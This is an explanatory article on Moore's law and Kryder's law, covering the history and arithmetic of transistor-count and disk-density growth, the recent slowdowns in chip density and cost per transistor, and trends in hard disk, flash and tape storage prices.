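# Moore's Law and Kryder's Law: Exponential Growth in Computing and Data Storage, Its Limits, and What It Implies for AI

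## What Moore's law and Kryder's law claim

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. It originated in a 1965 article by Gordon Moore, who was then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and helped found Intel three years later. Kryder's law is a newer and less precise claim that the amount of data a hard disk holds per square inch was growing exponentially, and faster than the number of transistors on a chip. The name comes from a 2005 magazine profile of Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often rely on trends like these, because AI systems need a great deal of computing and storage. How far forecasts can rely on them depends partly on exactly which quantities the trends describe.

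A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. Computers do arithmetic with large numbers of these switches wired together. At first, engineers bought transistors individually and soldered them into circuits. To make a chip, or integrated circuit, manufacturers form the transistors and their wiring together on one piece of silicon. They print the pattern of many identical chips onto a thin round wafer, then cut the wafer into separate chips.

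A hard disk spins under a small head, which stores data by magnetising tiny patches of the surface in one of two directions, one for 0 and the other for 1. Each 0 or 1 is a bit, and the number of bits per square inch is the areal density. The first disk drive, which IBM introduced in 1956, stored 2,000 bits per square inch, enough for about 250 letters of text.

### Moore's papers of 1965 and 1975

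In 1965, Moore was concerned with the price of integrated circuits, which went mostly to the military and cost more than the same circuits built from separate parts. Critics also expected the factories to fail because so few transistors worked. Moore recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006) that only 10 to 20 percent of the transistors on a wafer worked at the time. The critics calculated that, even at 20 percent, all eight transistors in an eight-transistor circuit would work in only 0.2^8 of cases, or fewer than three in a million.

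Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, replied that ordinary integrated circuits already had yields (the share that work) comparable to those of single devices. His main argument concerned how many components should share a chip. Suppose a chip costs K to make, holds n components and works with probability y(n). Each working component then costs

K / (n × y(n)).

When a chip has few components, nearly every chip works, so doubling the number of components almost halves the cost of each. When a chip has many, the yield collapses because defects fall at random on the silicon, and a circuit that uses more silicon is more likely to contain one (Mollick, 2006). Cost per component therefore follows a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point gives the number of components per chip that minimizes this cost.

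In a later talk, *1995 SPIE Speech* (1995), Moore put that point at about ten components for 1962, counting transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors. By 1965 it had risen to 50. He expected 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975, growth of "roughly a factor of two per year". He based this projection on only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, and he did not call it a law. Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, coined the name "Moore's law" years later.

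Tom Halfhill complained in Microprocessor Report (2004) that Moore's numbers do not add up, since ten doublings from 50 make 51,200, not 65,000. But Moore started his line with the single transistor that Fairchild introduced in 1959, and sixteen annual doublings from there give 65,536 in 1975. His figure of 1,000 for 1970 fits neither starting point, and he seems to have meant it as a rough reading of his cost curves.

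Ten years later, Moore's *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) reported that the most complex chips had followed the trend, and divided the growth since 1959 into three factors. The largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines had contributed a factor of about 32. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", which largely meant eliminating wasted space.

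Moore thought the cleverness was nearly used up, because the newest memory chips, charge-coupled devices (CCDs), already packed their parts almost as tightly as possible. Area and finer lines together had given a factor of 640, or 9.3 doublings, and cleverness had given another 6.6. Without those 6.6, there would have been one doubling about every 21 months over the sixteen years. Moore rounded cleverness's share of the doublings up to half, and so arrived at a doubling every two years.

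He also allowed five years for the change, because he expected new CCD memories to keep up the yearly doubling until about 1980. But stray radiation from the packaging, it turned out, could erase stored bits. Intel released no CCD memories after its first, and the slope changed at once. Intel's *Press Kit* still defines the law by the two-year figure, "with minimal rise in cost".

Moore plotted circuits near the limit of what factories could make, not a sample of ordinary chips. He left 1965 to 1968 blank because he could find hardly any products near that limit. Mollick traces the popular belief in one smooth, unbroken law to two 1977 articles by Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Intel, who reprinted the graph without the condition that circuits be near the limit.

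### Doubling times and annual rates

A quantity that grows by a fraction r each year doubles after T years, where (1 + r)^T = 2. Taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r).

At 41 percent growth a year, the doubling time T is two years, because 1.41 × 1.41 is about 2. At 50 percent a year, a quantity doubles in 20.5 months. For two measurements N₁ and N₂ taken t years apart, the doubling time is t × ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁).

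Engineers usually plot such growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Steady exponential growth then makes a straight line, and a faster rate makes a steeper one. Take a graph on which each centimetre of height means a factor of ten:

| Doubling time | Annual growth | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 40 years | Height after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 1,024-fold | 1.1 trillion-fold | 12.0 cm |
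| 18 months | 59% | 102-fold | 107 million-fold | 8.0 cm |
| 24 months | 41% | 32-fold | 1.05 million-fold | 6.0 cm |
| 26 months | 38% | 25-fold | 360,000-fold | 5.6 cm |

The two-centimetre gap between the ends of the 18-month and 24-month lines represents a factor of 100. Even the two-month difference in the last two rows grows to nearly a factor of three.

Halfhill also compared doubling periods against real chips. Starting from 50 components in 1965, he projected 27.4 trillion for 2004 with doubling every 12 months, 3.3 billion with 18 months and 37 million with 24. The Intel processors he listed for 2004 had between 125 million and 592 million transistors. He judged the 24-month curve about right, though it is low by a factor of three or more. It also differs from Moore's proposal of yearly doubling up to 1975 and doubling every two years after that, which would give about 1.2 billion,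 twice as many as the largest of those chips had.

### Where the 18 months comes from

The most quoted version of Moore's law gives a doubling time of 18 months, but Moore said in a 1997 interview with Scientific American, *Gordon E. Moore*, "I never said 18 months." Moore (2003), in *Keynote Transcript*, attributed the figure to an Intel colleague, Dave House, who was talking about processor performance and expected it to rise somewhat faster than the number of components. Moore's own data for Intel processors since 1971 showed that performance had doubled about every 20 months.

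There are rival accounts of the 18-month figure. Halfhill thought that people had simply split the difference between 12 and 24 months. Brenner (2001), in *More on Moore's Law*, held that the doubling time really was 18 months for about a decade from the mid-1970s. Brenner's own figures give that little support, since Intel processors went from 29,000 transistors in 1980 to 1.2 million in 1990, a doubling every 22 months. Moore's account is the most convincing of the three, because he knew House and could say which quantity House meant.

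Whatever its origin, the 18-month figure soon lost its connection to any particular measurement. Brenner wrote to correct a published chart whose line showed processors doubling every 26 months, but whose caption gave "a factor of four every three years", which is a doubling every 18 months.

### The 2005 article on Kryder

In August 2005 Chip Walter profiled Kryder in the Scientific American article *Kryder's Law*. Kryder had spent much of his career at Carnegie Mellon University, where he founded a research centre for data storage. In 1990, when disks held around 100 million bits per square inch, he set the centre the goal of demonstrating 4 billion, which it achieved in four years. By 2005 Seagate was shipping drives with 110 billion. Walter reported that density had risen 50-million-fold since 1956, to 100 billion bits, and that disks had improved 1,000-fold "inside of a decade and a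 half", a rate Moore called "flabbergasting".

Walter's article is titled "Kryder's Law," but he gave no formula or doubling time for disks and attributed none to Kryder. Readers have had to derive a rate from his figures, and the result depends on which figures they use.

| Period | Growth in areal density | Doubling time | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 to 2005 | 50 million-fold | 23.0 months | 44% |
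| 1956 to 1990 | 50,000-fold | 26.1 months | 37% |
| 1990 to 2005 | 1,000-fold | 18.1 months | 58% |
| 1990 disks to the laboratory result four years later | 40-fold | 9.0 months | 151% |
| Kryder's expectation in 2005: a trillion bits in about six years | 9-fold | 22.6 months | 44% |
| A version in later circulation: 10.5 years | 1,000-fold | 12.6 months | 93% |

The last row does not come from the article. It appears, for example, in Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* (2008) as a thousandfold increase every 10.5 years, or a doubling every 13 months. The magazine then faulted the industry for growing at only 30 to 40 percent a year. The Register (2014) read the same 2005 article as saying that density would more than double every two years, which is much closer to Walter's long-run figures. (However, it spread the growth over 41 years, and 1956 to 2005 is 49 years.) Kryder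 himself also hoped for close to a two-year doubling after 2005. Comparing the later slowdown of disks with a 13-month doubling therefore uses a rate that neither Kryder nor Walter offered.

Walter's claim that storage grows faster than computing has a similar weakness, because it rests on fifteen good years for disks. The line under his headline calls a doubling every 18 months "a snail's pace" beside the growth of disks, but the thousandfold gain disks made in fifteen years is also a doubling every 18 months. Disks did grow faster than chips in that period if chips doubled about every two years, as Brenner found for the 1990s. Over the long run, the two grew at the same rate. The Computer History Museum's *2015* has transistor counts growing by 41 percent a year from 1971 to 2015, and its figures for areal density from 1957 to 2015 also work out to 41 percent a year.

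### Count, density, speed, price and energy

People disagree about rates partly because they use the name "Moore's law" for several quantities. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* describes how interpretations of the law spread from the cost of making chips to processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development. The abstract of *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021) notes that by then many people stated the law in terms of how many computations a given sum will buy.

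The number of transistors on a chip is their density multiplied by the chip's area, so the number grows faster than the density when chips get larger. Mollick fitted a curve to 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months. Brenner cites a figure of about 20 months for the doubling of the number of bits on a memory chip. The two figures may not cover exactly the same years, but growth in chip area would account for a gap of this kind.

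A chip's speed can change even if its transistor count does not. Intel's 486 processor ran 20 million instructions per second in 1989, and a version with the same number of transistors ran 41 million in 1991. In disks, speed has lagged far behind density because reading and writing depend on a spinning platter and a moving arm.

Price falls in step with rising density only if the price of a given area of silicon or disk stays the same. For chips it roughly did. Moore liked to compare the chip industry to a real estate business that had charged about a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in it, so doubling the number of transistors per acre halved the price of each. Even when the price per area is constant, the percentage fall in price is smaller than the percentage growth in density. If density grows by 41 percent a year and the disk costs the same, the price of a gigabyte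 falls by 29 percent a year (1 − 1/1.41). That yearly fall in price is the Kryder rate, although some writers use the term for growth in density. Price can also stop following density, and *Moore's Law Realities for Recording Systems and Memory Storage Components* (Pelletier, 2017) reports the conclusion of two IBM researchers that storage no longer doubles in density and halves in cost every two years.

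Energy use is a separate matter from transistor counts. Moore noted in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit of area. Engineers later made this precise as Dennard scaling, the rule that power per unit of area stays constant as transistors shrink. The rule held until about 2005, but transistor counts kept rising after that.

These trends describe what an industry achieved with large and growing research budgets, and are not laws of physics. The industry's knowledge of the trends has also affected them. Moore called his law a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies know they must keep up with it to compete and spend what that takes. Once chip makers recognised that a new generation of manufacturing arrived every three years, they moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of one another. Moore also said that no physical quantity can grow exponentially forever,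 and gave wafer size as an example. Extending the growth he described in a 1975 talk gave wafers 57 inches across by 2000, but the large wafers of 2006 measured 300 millimetres, about 12 inches.

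## Records of transistor counts, density and cost

The Intel 4004 of 1971, the first single-chip microprocessor, had about 2,250 transistors. In January 2026 Nvidia, which designs many of the processors that AI runs on, introduced one called Rubin with 336 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). That is about 150 million times as many, or one doubling every 24 months for 55 years. By this count, Moore's law has held almost exactly. But Rubin is a package of two very large chips and two smaller ones that Nvidia connects closely enough to work as one processor. Transistor counts per chip and per unit of area have both grown more slowly in recent years.

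### Transistors per package, per chip and per square millimetre

| Year | Processor | Transistors | Area (mm²) | Transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 2,250 | 12 | 188 |
| 1978 | Intel 8086 | 29,000 | 33 | 880 |
| 1989 | Intel 486 | 1.18 million | 173 | 6,800 |
| 2000 | Intel Pentium 4 | 42 million | 217 | 194,000 |
| 2006 | Intel Core 2 Duo | 291 million | 143 | 2.0 million |
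| 2012 | Nvidia GK110 | 7.1 billion | 561 | 12.6 million |
| 2016 | Nvidia GP100 | 15.3 billion | 610 | 25.1 million |
| 2020 | Nvidia GA100 | 54.2 billion | 826 | 65.6 million |
| 2022 | Nvidia GH100 | 80 billion | 814 | 98.3 million |
| 2024 | Nvidia Blackwell (two chips) | 208 billion | | |
| 2026 | Nvidia Rubin (two large chips, two small) | 336 billion | | |

The table moves from Intel to Nvidia because graphics processors (GPUs), which do much of the computing in AI, came to have far more transistors than desktop processors. The long-run doubling times below come from fitting straight lines to the logarithms of these figures. The recent doubling times come from comparing two products, with each Blackwell chip counted as half of its package.

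| Quantity | Doubling time since 1971 | Doubling time since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per package | 24 months | 27 months (to 2026) |
| Transistors per chip | 24 months | 51 months (to 2024) |
| Transistors per mm² | 31 months | 41 months (Nvidia, to 2022); 80 months (Apple, to 2023) |

The number of transistors in a package depends on how many chips it contains and on their density and area. Between the 4004 and the GH100, density rose about 520,000-fold and area 68-fold. *The Node Is Nonsense*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, estimates that transistors' linear dimensions have shrunk about 1,000-fold since 1971, which alone would fit a million times as many transistors in the same area. The actual gain in processor density is about half that, partly because the wiring between transistors also takes up space.

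Chip area has stopped growing. A lithography machine, which prints the circuit pattern, can cover only a limited area in one exposure, and Nvidia's largest chips have been close to that limit since 2017, when one measured 815 square millimetres. So Nvidia began putting two in each package. Transistors per package rose 4.2-fold from the GH100 to Rubin, which is about two doublings at 23 months each, but about one of those doublings came from using twice as much silicon.

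Density is easiest to follow within a single product line. Apple's phone processors went from 9.8 million transistors per square millimetre in 2013 to 134 million in 2020, doubling every 22 months. Growth then slowed to a doubling time of nearly seven years, with density reaching 183 million in 2023. Nvidia's largest gaming chip had 125 million transistors per square millimetre in 2022, and its 2025 successor had 123 million because the company stayed with the same family of manufacturing processes.

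People can therefore cite the same processors as evidence that Moore's Law still holds or that it has ended. Counting per package also sets no clear limit on how much hardware to include. In 2020 Cerebras sold a whole wafer as one processor with 2.6 trillion transistors, and SiliconANGLE reports 220 trillion for a full rack of Rubin hardware. Moore's 1965 argument was about the cost of each component, and adding a second maximum-size chip to a package increases the transistor count without making any transistor cheaper.

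### TSMC's plans to 2029

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple, Nvidia and many others, publishes the density it expects from each new manufacturing generation, or process node. Node names once referred to a length in nanometres, but current names such as N2 no longer correspond to the size of any part of the transistor.

For decades, each new generation of manufacturing technology, or node, roughly doubled transistor density. According to the economist Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2020), each node reduced the smallest printable feature by 30 percent, which halves the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). New nodes came every three years until the mid-1990s, then every two. Actual processors did somewhat worse. By Intel's own figures, the area per transistor fell by 38 percent per node from 2002 to 2012, so density increased by a factor of 1.6 rather than 2. Flamm attributes the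 shortfall mainly to increasingly complex wiring. Density increased more at the next node, in 2014, which brought the average for 2002 to 2014 to a doubling about every 31 months, the same as in the long-run record above.

The gains that TSMC now plans are much smaller. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) lists them:

| New node | Compared with | Density gain | Volume production |
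|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | N2P | 1.07 to 1.10 times (mixed chip) | 2027 |
| N2U | N2P | 1.02 to 1.03 times (logic only) | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | 1.2 times (mixed chip), 1.23 times (logic only) | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | about 1.06 times | 2029 |
| A12 | A16 | no figure given | 2029 |

If N2 and A14 are three years apart, the implied doubling time is

3 × ln 2 / ln 1.2 = 11.4 years.

At the pace of the step from A14 to A13, 6 percent in one year, density would take about twelve years to double. This growth is roughly a quarter of the rate Flamm describes for the decades before the mid-1990s, and less than a fifth of the later rate of doubling every two years. These are a manufacturer's targets, so finished chips may do better or worse, but TSMC has little reason to understate them. TSMC also promises that A14 will use 25 to 30 percent less power than N2 at the same speed, and A16 supplies power from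 the back of the chip, a change aimed at AI and other data-centre processors.

TSMC's "mixed" figure refers to a chip that is 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analog circuits, which do not shrink equally. Logic circuits do the arithmetic and control, and engineers can make them denser by rearranging them as well as by shrinking the transistors. SRAM is the fast memory on a processor chip. Its standard cell uses six transistors to hold one bit, and engineers have been compressing the cell's layout for decades, so little empty space remains. The transistors in a cell must also match closely to hold the bit reliably, and random differences between transistors matter more as they shrink. Analog circuits handle continuously varying voltages, for example in the chip's external connections. Their size depends on the current they must carry and the electrical noise they can tolerate,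 which a finer manufacturing process does not change.

TSMC's figures for A14 allow a rough comparison of logic with SRAM and analog. If logic density improves 1.23-fold and whole-chip density 1.2-fold, the density of SRAM and analog together must improve about 1.17-fold. Since TSMC may have rounded the 1.2, the SRAM and analog improvement could be anywhere from about 1.08-fold to 1.27-fold.

Some designers now put these circuits on separate chips. In its Navi 31 graphics processor (2022), AMD put most of the logic on one chip with 132 million transistors per square millimetre, and memory and memory connections on six small chips made with an older process, with 55 million per square millimetre. Because finished products mix logic with less dense circuits, their densities are not comparable with those analysts quote for a node. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance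 Trap* cites an estimate of about 313 million per square millimetre for the densest logic at a 2-nanometre-class node. Comparing that with the 183 million of Apple's 2023 phone processor would greatly exaggerate the growth in density.

### Cost per transistor

The cost of a transistor follows from the price of a wafer and the number of working transistors on it:

cost per transistor = W / (A × Y × D),

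where W is the price of a processed wafer, A its area, Y the share of that area that ends up in working chips, and D the density. Flamm uses the same relation, with the first three terms combined into a cost per area of good silicon.

Take Intel's node of 2014, which it called 14 nanometres. Flamm estimates that a wafer cost $6,225 to $9,960 to produce. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, and an Intel desktop processor of 2015 had 14.3 million transistors in each. This makes about a trillion transistors per wafer, or $6 to $10 per billion if every chip worked. The same calculation for a 2002 processor at the 130-nanometre node, with a wafer at $2,500 to $4,000 and 379,000 transistors per square millimetre, gives $93 to $149 per billion. The cost of a transistor thus fell about 15-fold in thirteen years, or 19 percent a year, even though the wafer became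 two and a half times as expensive. (The calculation assumes wafers of the same size at both dates.)

If yields stay the same, transistors get cheaper only when density rises by a larger factor than the wafer price. When a node doubled density, transistors got cheaper as long as the wafer price rose by less than 100 percent. That limit is 20 percent for A14 and 7 to 10 percent for A16. Hutcheson makes the same argument in *Moore's Law broken?* using only general inflation. At 4 percent a year, prices rise 8.2 percent in two years, so a 7 percent gain in density leaves each transistor about 1 percent more expensive, before adding the cost of any extra manufacturing steps.

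It is harder to establish whether the cost per transistor has stopped falling, because manufacturers keep their wafer prices secret and outsiders have to estimate them. Or-Bach, who runs a company that develops stacked chips as an alternative to shrinking transistors, argued in 2014 that the decline had ended at the 28-nanometre node, which TSMC had brought into mass production in 2012. Milind Shah of Google reached the same conclusion at an industry conference in 2023. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, he found that 100 million gates, the small groups of transistors that carry out logical operations, cost more than they had in 2012. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* described the increase at the 5- and 3-nanometre nodes as slight, and asked how the finding could be right.

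In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) estimates a steeper rise, from about $5.40 per billion transistors for a large AI chip at TSMC's N5 node, which reached products in 2020, to about $11 at A16. He estimates that costs were nearly flat until the N3E node and rise clearly at N2 and A16. At these prices, the 80 billion transistors of a GH100 would cost about $430 at N5 and $880 at A16. Bajarin's model is proprietary and relies on estimated wafer prices and yields, and he trusts the direction of the trend more than the dollar figures.

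Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM objected in a conference keynote that all the graphs of rising costs came from a single report by the consultancy IBS, which was based on a model. Cadence, a supplier of chip design software, recounted the talk and noted that Intel considered itself on track. In 2015 Intel told investors that its cost per transistor was still falling, by 19 percent a year at its newest node. But Flamm found that this presentation contradicted one from 2012. If the cost at the 2004 node is set to 100, the cost by 2012 was 11 in the earlier presentation and 26 in the later one. The smaller past declines in the 2015 presentation made the latest decline look like an acceleration. Flamm suspects that Intel had switched from the density of actual chips to a theoretical density. Intel also expected its next node to reduce the cost by another 41 percent. That node took until 2019,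 five years after the last, so even if the cost fell as much as Intel expected, the decline was only about 10 percent a year.

Both sides could have been right about their own products. To print a design, a manufacturer needs a set of patterned plates called masks, and Flamm cites estimates of $10 million to $18 million for a set at the 14-nanometre node. This adds $2,000 to $3,600 per wafer over a run of 5,000 wafers, but $20,000 to $36,000 over a run of 500, which is several times the cost of producing the wafer. Intel sold perhaps 300 to 400 million processors in 2014, so it could spread the cost of masks over many more chips than most of its competitors could.

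Customers' behaviour is better evidence than any of the models. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre node and kept designing graphics processors for 28 nanometres for five years, until 2016. Samsung's director of foundry marketing also said publicly that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nanometres, which a seller has no obvious motive to invent. The rapid decline in cost per transistor probably ended between 2012 and 2014 for most chip designers, and a few years later for Intel. Without real wafer prices, it remains uncertain whether costs have since stayed flat or doubled.

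### Price indexes for processors

Economists have studied the prices of finished chips. Because each year's chips are better than the last year's, they need a price index that holds quality constant. A matched-model index follows the price of the same chip from one period to the next. A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how much of a chip's price is due to its characteristics, and treats the remaining change over time as the true change in price.

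*How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) compares several price indexes for Intel's desktop processors. Their preferred index measures quality by scores on SPEC, a standard set of test programs, and uses only prices from a chip's first year on sale. Another uses technical characteristics such as clock speed (processing cycles per second) and memory size. The official US index is a matched-model index.

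| Annual change in price | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC performance, early prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Technical characteristics, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Official US index | −48% | −26% | −6% |

All three agree until 2004. Heat then stopped clock speeds from rising, but performance in the tests still grew by 29 percent a year until 2013, largely because Intel put several processing units on each chip. An index that weights clock speed heavily captures little of this improvement. Byrne and colleagues also found that Intel had stopped reducing the list prices of older chips. Every model from 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, but only about 20 percent of those introduced after 2009 did. If large customers received discounts that the list did not show, an index that follows the same chips would miss them.

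Flamm uses chip characteristics in his price index and finds two slowdowns. The annual price declines were 50 percent from late 2001 to early 2004, 10 percent until 2006, 35 percent until 2009, 13 percent until late 2010 and only 3.5 percent from then until 2014. He argues that characteristics affect both what a chip costs to make and what buyers will pay for it, so a regression that uses only performance omits part of what determines the price. In a market he simulated, the true price fell by $10, but using performance alone in the regression gave an estimated fall of $75. He also cites work by Sawyer and So, who added characteristics to the SPEC scores and found much smaller price declines in recent years. Flamm found no change after 2006 in the relationship between retail prices and Intel's list prices for 163 processors, which is evidence against growing hidden discounts.

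Flamm's simulation shows that a large bias is possible, but the size of the bias depends on the numbers he chose. Byrne and colleagues counter his estimate of 3.5 percent by pointing out that the list prices of newly introduced chips fell by 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013 while the chips got better, so the price at constant quality must have fallen faster than that, at least for these chips. The true rate after 2010 therefore probably lies between the two estimates.

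Memory chip prices avoid most of the problem because buyers mainly want bits. South Korea's export price index for DRAM, the main working memory of computers, fell by 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose by 2 percent a year until 2016. This supports Flamm's view that something changed around 2011, although by then three companies made 80 to 90 percent of the world's DRAM and may have had more power over prices. Intel set out to raise its profit margins from about 2010, so processor prices may also have fallen more slowly than costs.

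### The chip makers' case

*Moore's Law is not Dead*, published by the chipmaker TSMC in 2019, argues that people who think the law has ended are confusing density with performance. Clock speeds stopped rising, but the paper argues that "Moore's Law is about density", which could keep increasing for many years. It also applies the idea to whole systems. Placing memory beside the processor in one package, or stacking chips, fits more circuitry into a given space and shortens the distance data must travel. Manufacturers might eventually build several layers of transistors on a single chip.

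TSMC was right that density would keep growing, but its roadmap now implies a doubling time of about eleven years for two-dimensional density, which the article used to define the law. The case for a two-year doubling therefore depends on packaging and stacking, which add to the cost because they use more silicon. Bajarin thinks AI companies will pay for it because they care more about a processor's work per watt and the revenue it can earn than about the price of each transistor. Customers with less to gain from the newest chips can stay with older nodes, as many already do.

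## Records of hard disk, flash and tape density and price

The densest hard disks of 2025 stored about 2.13 trillion bits per square inch, roughly a billion times as many as IBM's first drive of 1956. Density grew by an average of 35 percent a year over those 69 years, but annual growth was near 100 percent around 2000 and has averaged less than 10 percent since 2012. Prices have followed density only loosely. From 2012 to 2025, the price of disk storage fell faster than the rise in density would explain, and in 2026 the price rose.

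### Hard disk density by period

A smaller bit has a weaker magnetic field, so disk makers could raise density quickly only when they had a head that detected weaker fields or a surface that held smaller bits reliably. Grochowski and Halem plotted IBM's drives against these inventions in *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems* (2003).

| Period | Annual growth in density | Doubling time | New component |
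|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 to 1990 | 37% on average, 25% for part of the period | 26 months (37 at the slower rate) | Thin-film head |
| 1991 to about 1997 | 60% | 18 months | Magnetoresistive head |
| About 1997 to 2003 | 100% | 12 months | Giant magnetoresistive head, coupled magnetic layers |
| 2005 to 2012 | 31% | 31 months | Perpendicular recording |
| 2012 to 2025 | 8.5% | 8.5 years | Shingled tracks |

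The rates of 25, 60 and 100 percent come from Grochowski and Halem. The row for 2005 to 2012 starts from the 110 billion bits of Seagate's 2005 drives and ends at about 740 billion, a figure obtained by extrapolating a later IBM series back to 2012.

Early heads read each bit with a coil. The magnetoresistive head, which drive makers adopted in 1991, uses a strip of metal whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field, so it can detect weaker signals. The later giant magnetoresistive head uses a stack of very thin layers whose resistance changes much more. Pairs of coupled magnetic layers on the disk then helped keep small bits stable. In perpendicular recording, the magnetisation points into or out of the disk instead of lying along it, so bits can be closer together.

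Hard disk density doubled every year only briefly. Grochowski and Halem put the increase since 1956 at about 35 million-fold, which implies 70 billion bits per square inch. They also wrote that a head capable of 100 billion would be two or three times ahead of drives in production, which implies 33 to 50 billion for those drives. Reaching 110 billion in 2005 from any of these figures requires growth of 25 to 82 percent a year, so density had probably stopped doubling every year before the name "Kryder's law" existed. Grochowski and Halem had predicted that the pace "must surely slow".

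The larger slowdown came around 2010. *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* (Rosenthal et al., 2012) reports that the industry had planned for growth of 40 percent a year, missed that target and cut its roadmap to at most 20 percent a year for the next five years. Actual growth turned out to be less than half that rate. Disk makers had planned to switch by early 2010 from perpendicular recording to heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), in which a laser heats the disk during writing. HAMR proved so difficult that Seagate began shipping it in quantity only in 2025. In the meantime, disk makers turned to shingled recording, which overlaps neighbouring tracks like roof tiles. This fits more tracks on the disk, but the drive can no longer rewrite one track without disturbing the next.

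### Disk, flash and tape from 2012 to 2025

The most useful record of the years since then comes from IBM's tape storage division. Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026) presented the latest version, *Data Storage Trends*, at the Library of Congress in March 2026. It covers hard disks, LTO tape (a widely used type of tape cartridge) and NAND flash, the chips in phones and solid-state drives (SSDs) that keep data without power.

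| 2012 to 2025 | Hard disk | Flash | LTO tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in density | 8.5% | 31% | 19% |
| Doubling time of density | 8.5 years | 2.6 years | 4.0 years |
| Best density in 2025 (billion bits per square inch) | 2,130 | 18,600 | 20 |
| Annual change in price per terabyte | −13% | −17% | −14% |
| Price per terabyte in 2025 | $15 | $66 to $70 | $2 |
| Exabytes shipped in 2025 | 1,645 | about 1,000 | 177 (in 2024) |

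The Kryder rate for disks over these thirteen years was 13 percent. Flash makers have sustained much faster density growth by stacking memory cells in layers and storing several bits in each cell.

Lauhoff and Shahidi take each year's density from the best product shipped that year, so a single model can set the figure before many people own one. The 2024 figure, for example, already included a 32-terabyte HAMR drive. For price, they divide an industry's total revenue by all the bits it shipped. The result is an average over every kind of drive, and it can fall when buyers change what they buy, even if no product gets cheaper. For example, if half of all terabytes go into small drives at $40 per terabyte and half into large drives at $15, the average is $27.50. If people then stop buying the small drives, the average drops by 45 percent, to $15. Something like this has happened, because laptops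 and desktops have moved to SSDs and disk makers now sell mostly large drives to data centres.

The flash price covers all chips, not finished SSDs, so it understates what a data centre pays for a flash drive. The tape price leaves out the tape drive and assumes that the data will compress, so video and other files that are already compressed cost more to store than the table suggests. Tape density growth also depends on which product is measured. A year earlier, *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2025) gave 26 percent for 2012 to 2023, but that series ended with a denser IBM cartridge instead of an LTO one, so the drop to 19 percent doesn't show that growth has slowed.

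One graph in the 2026 talk puts disk density growth at about 11 percent a year, but the talk's summary table gives 8.5 percent, and the slides do not explain the difference. The same graph showed "~8%" in 2025. A different starting date could explain the change. The new data are not enough to explain it, because density rose by 18 percent between the two talks, from about 1,800 to 2,130 billion bits per square inch, and one such year lifts a twelve-year average of 8 percent only to 8.8. In his notes on the meeting, *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026), David Rosenthal of Stanford University Libraries interprets the 11 percent as the rate since about 2010. The two rates are compatible if density grew by about 29 percent a year from 2010 to 2012, which is close to the 31 percent average for 2005 to 2012. So 8.5 percent is the better figure for the period after the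 slowdown, and 11 percent probably includes the last two years before it.

### Why price and density come apart

The price of storing one bit on a disk depends on density and on four other things:

price per bit = C / ((1 − m) × D × A × n),

where C is the cost of making the drive, m the maker's gross margin (the share of the price left after that cost), D the areal density, A the usable area of one disk surface and n the number of surfaces. If only D changes, the price is inversely proportional to density. Grochowski and Halem used this rule to predict that density growth of 60 and 100 percent would lower prices by 37 and 50 percent a year, and found that actual prices matched. Writers on storage often skip the conversion. Rosenthal and colleagues, for instance, equate 40 percent growth in density with a 40 percent fall in cost, where the rule gives 29 percent.

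In *BIts per square inch vs. Dollars per GB* (2012), David Rosenthal reports his co-author Daniel Rosenthal's finding that density accounted for about three quarters of the fall in hard disk price per gigabyte over the previous two decades. He suggests that the remaining quarter came about because makers spread their fixed costs over more drives each year, manufacturing improved, and competition reduced their margins. By 2012 he thought all three trends had reversed: drive sales were falling, HAMR was extraordinarily hard to make, and margins had risen sharply.

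The 2011 floods in Thailand were a major reason disk makers' margins rose. Rosenthal and colleagues report that the floods destroyed about 40 percent of the world's capacity to make disk drives, and that prices doubled almost overnight. Mergers also left Western Digital and Seagate with more than 85 percent of the market. Western Digital's margin rose from about 6 percent before the floods to 16 percent, and Seagate's from 3 to 37 percent. With the same technology and manufacturing cost, a rise in margin from 3 to 37 percent makes a drive 54 percent more expensive (0.97/0.63 = 1.54).

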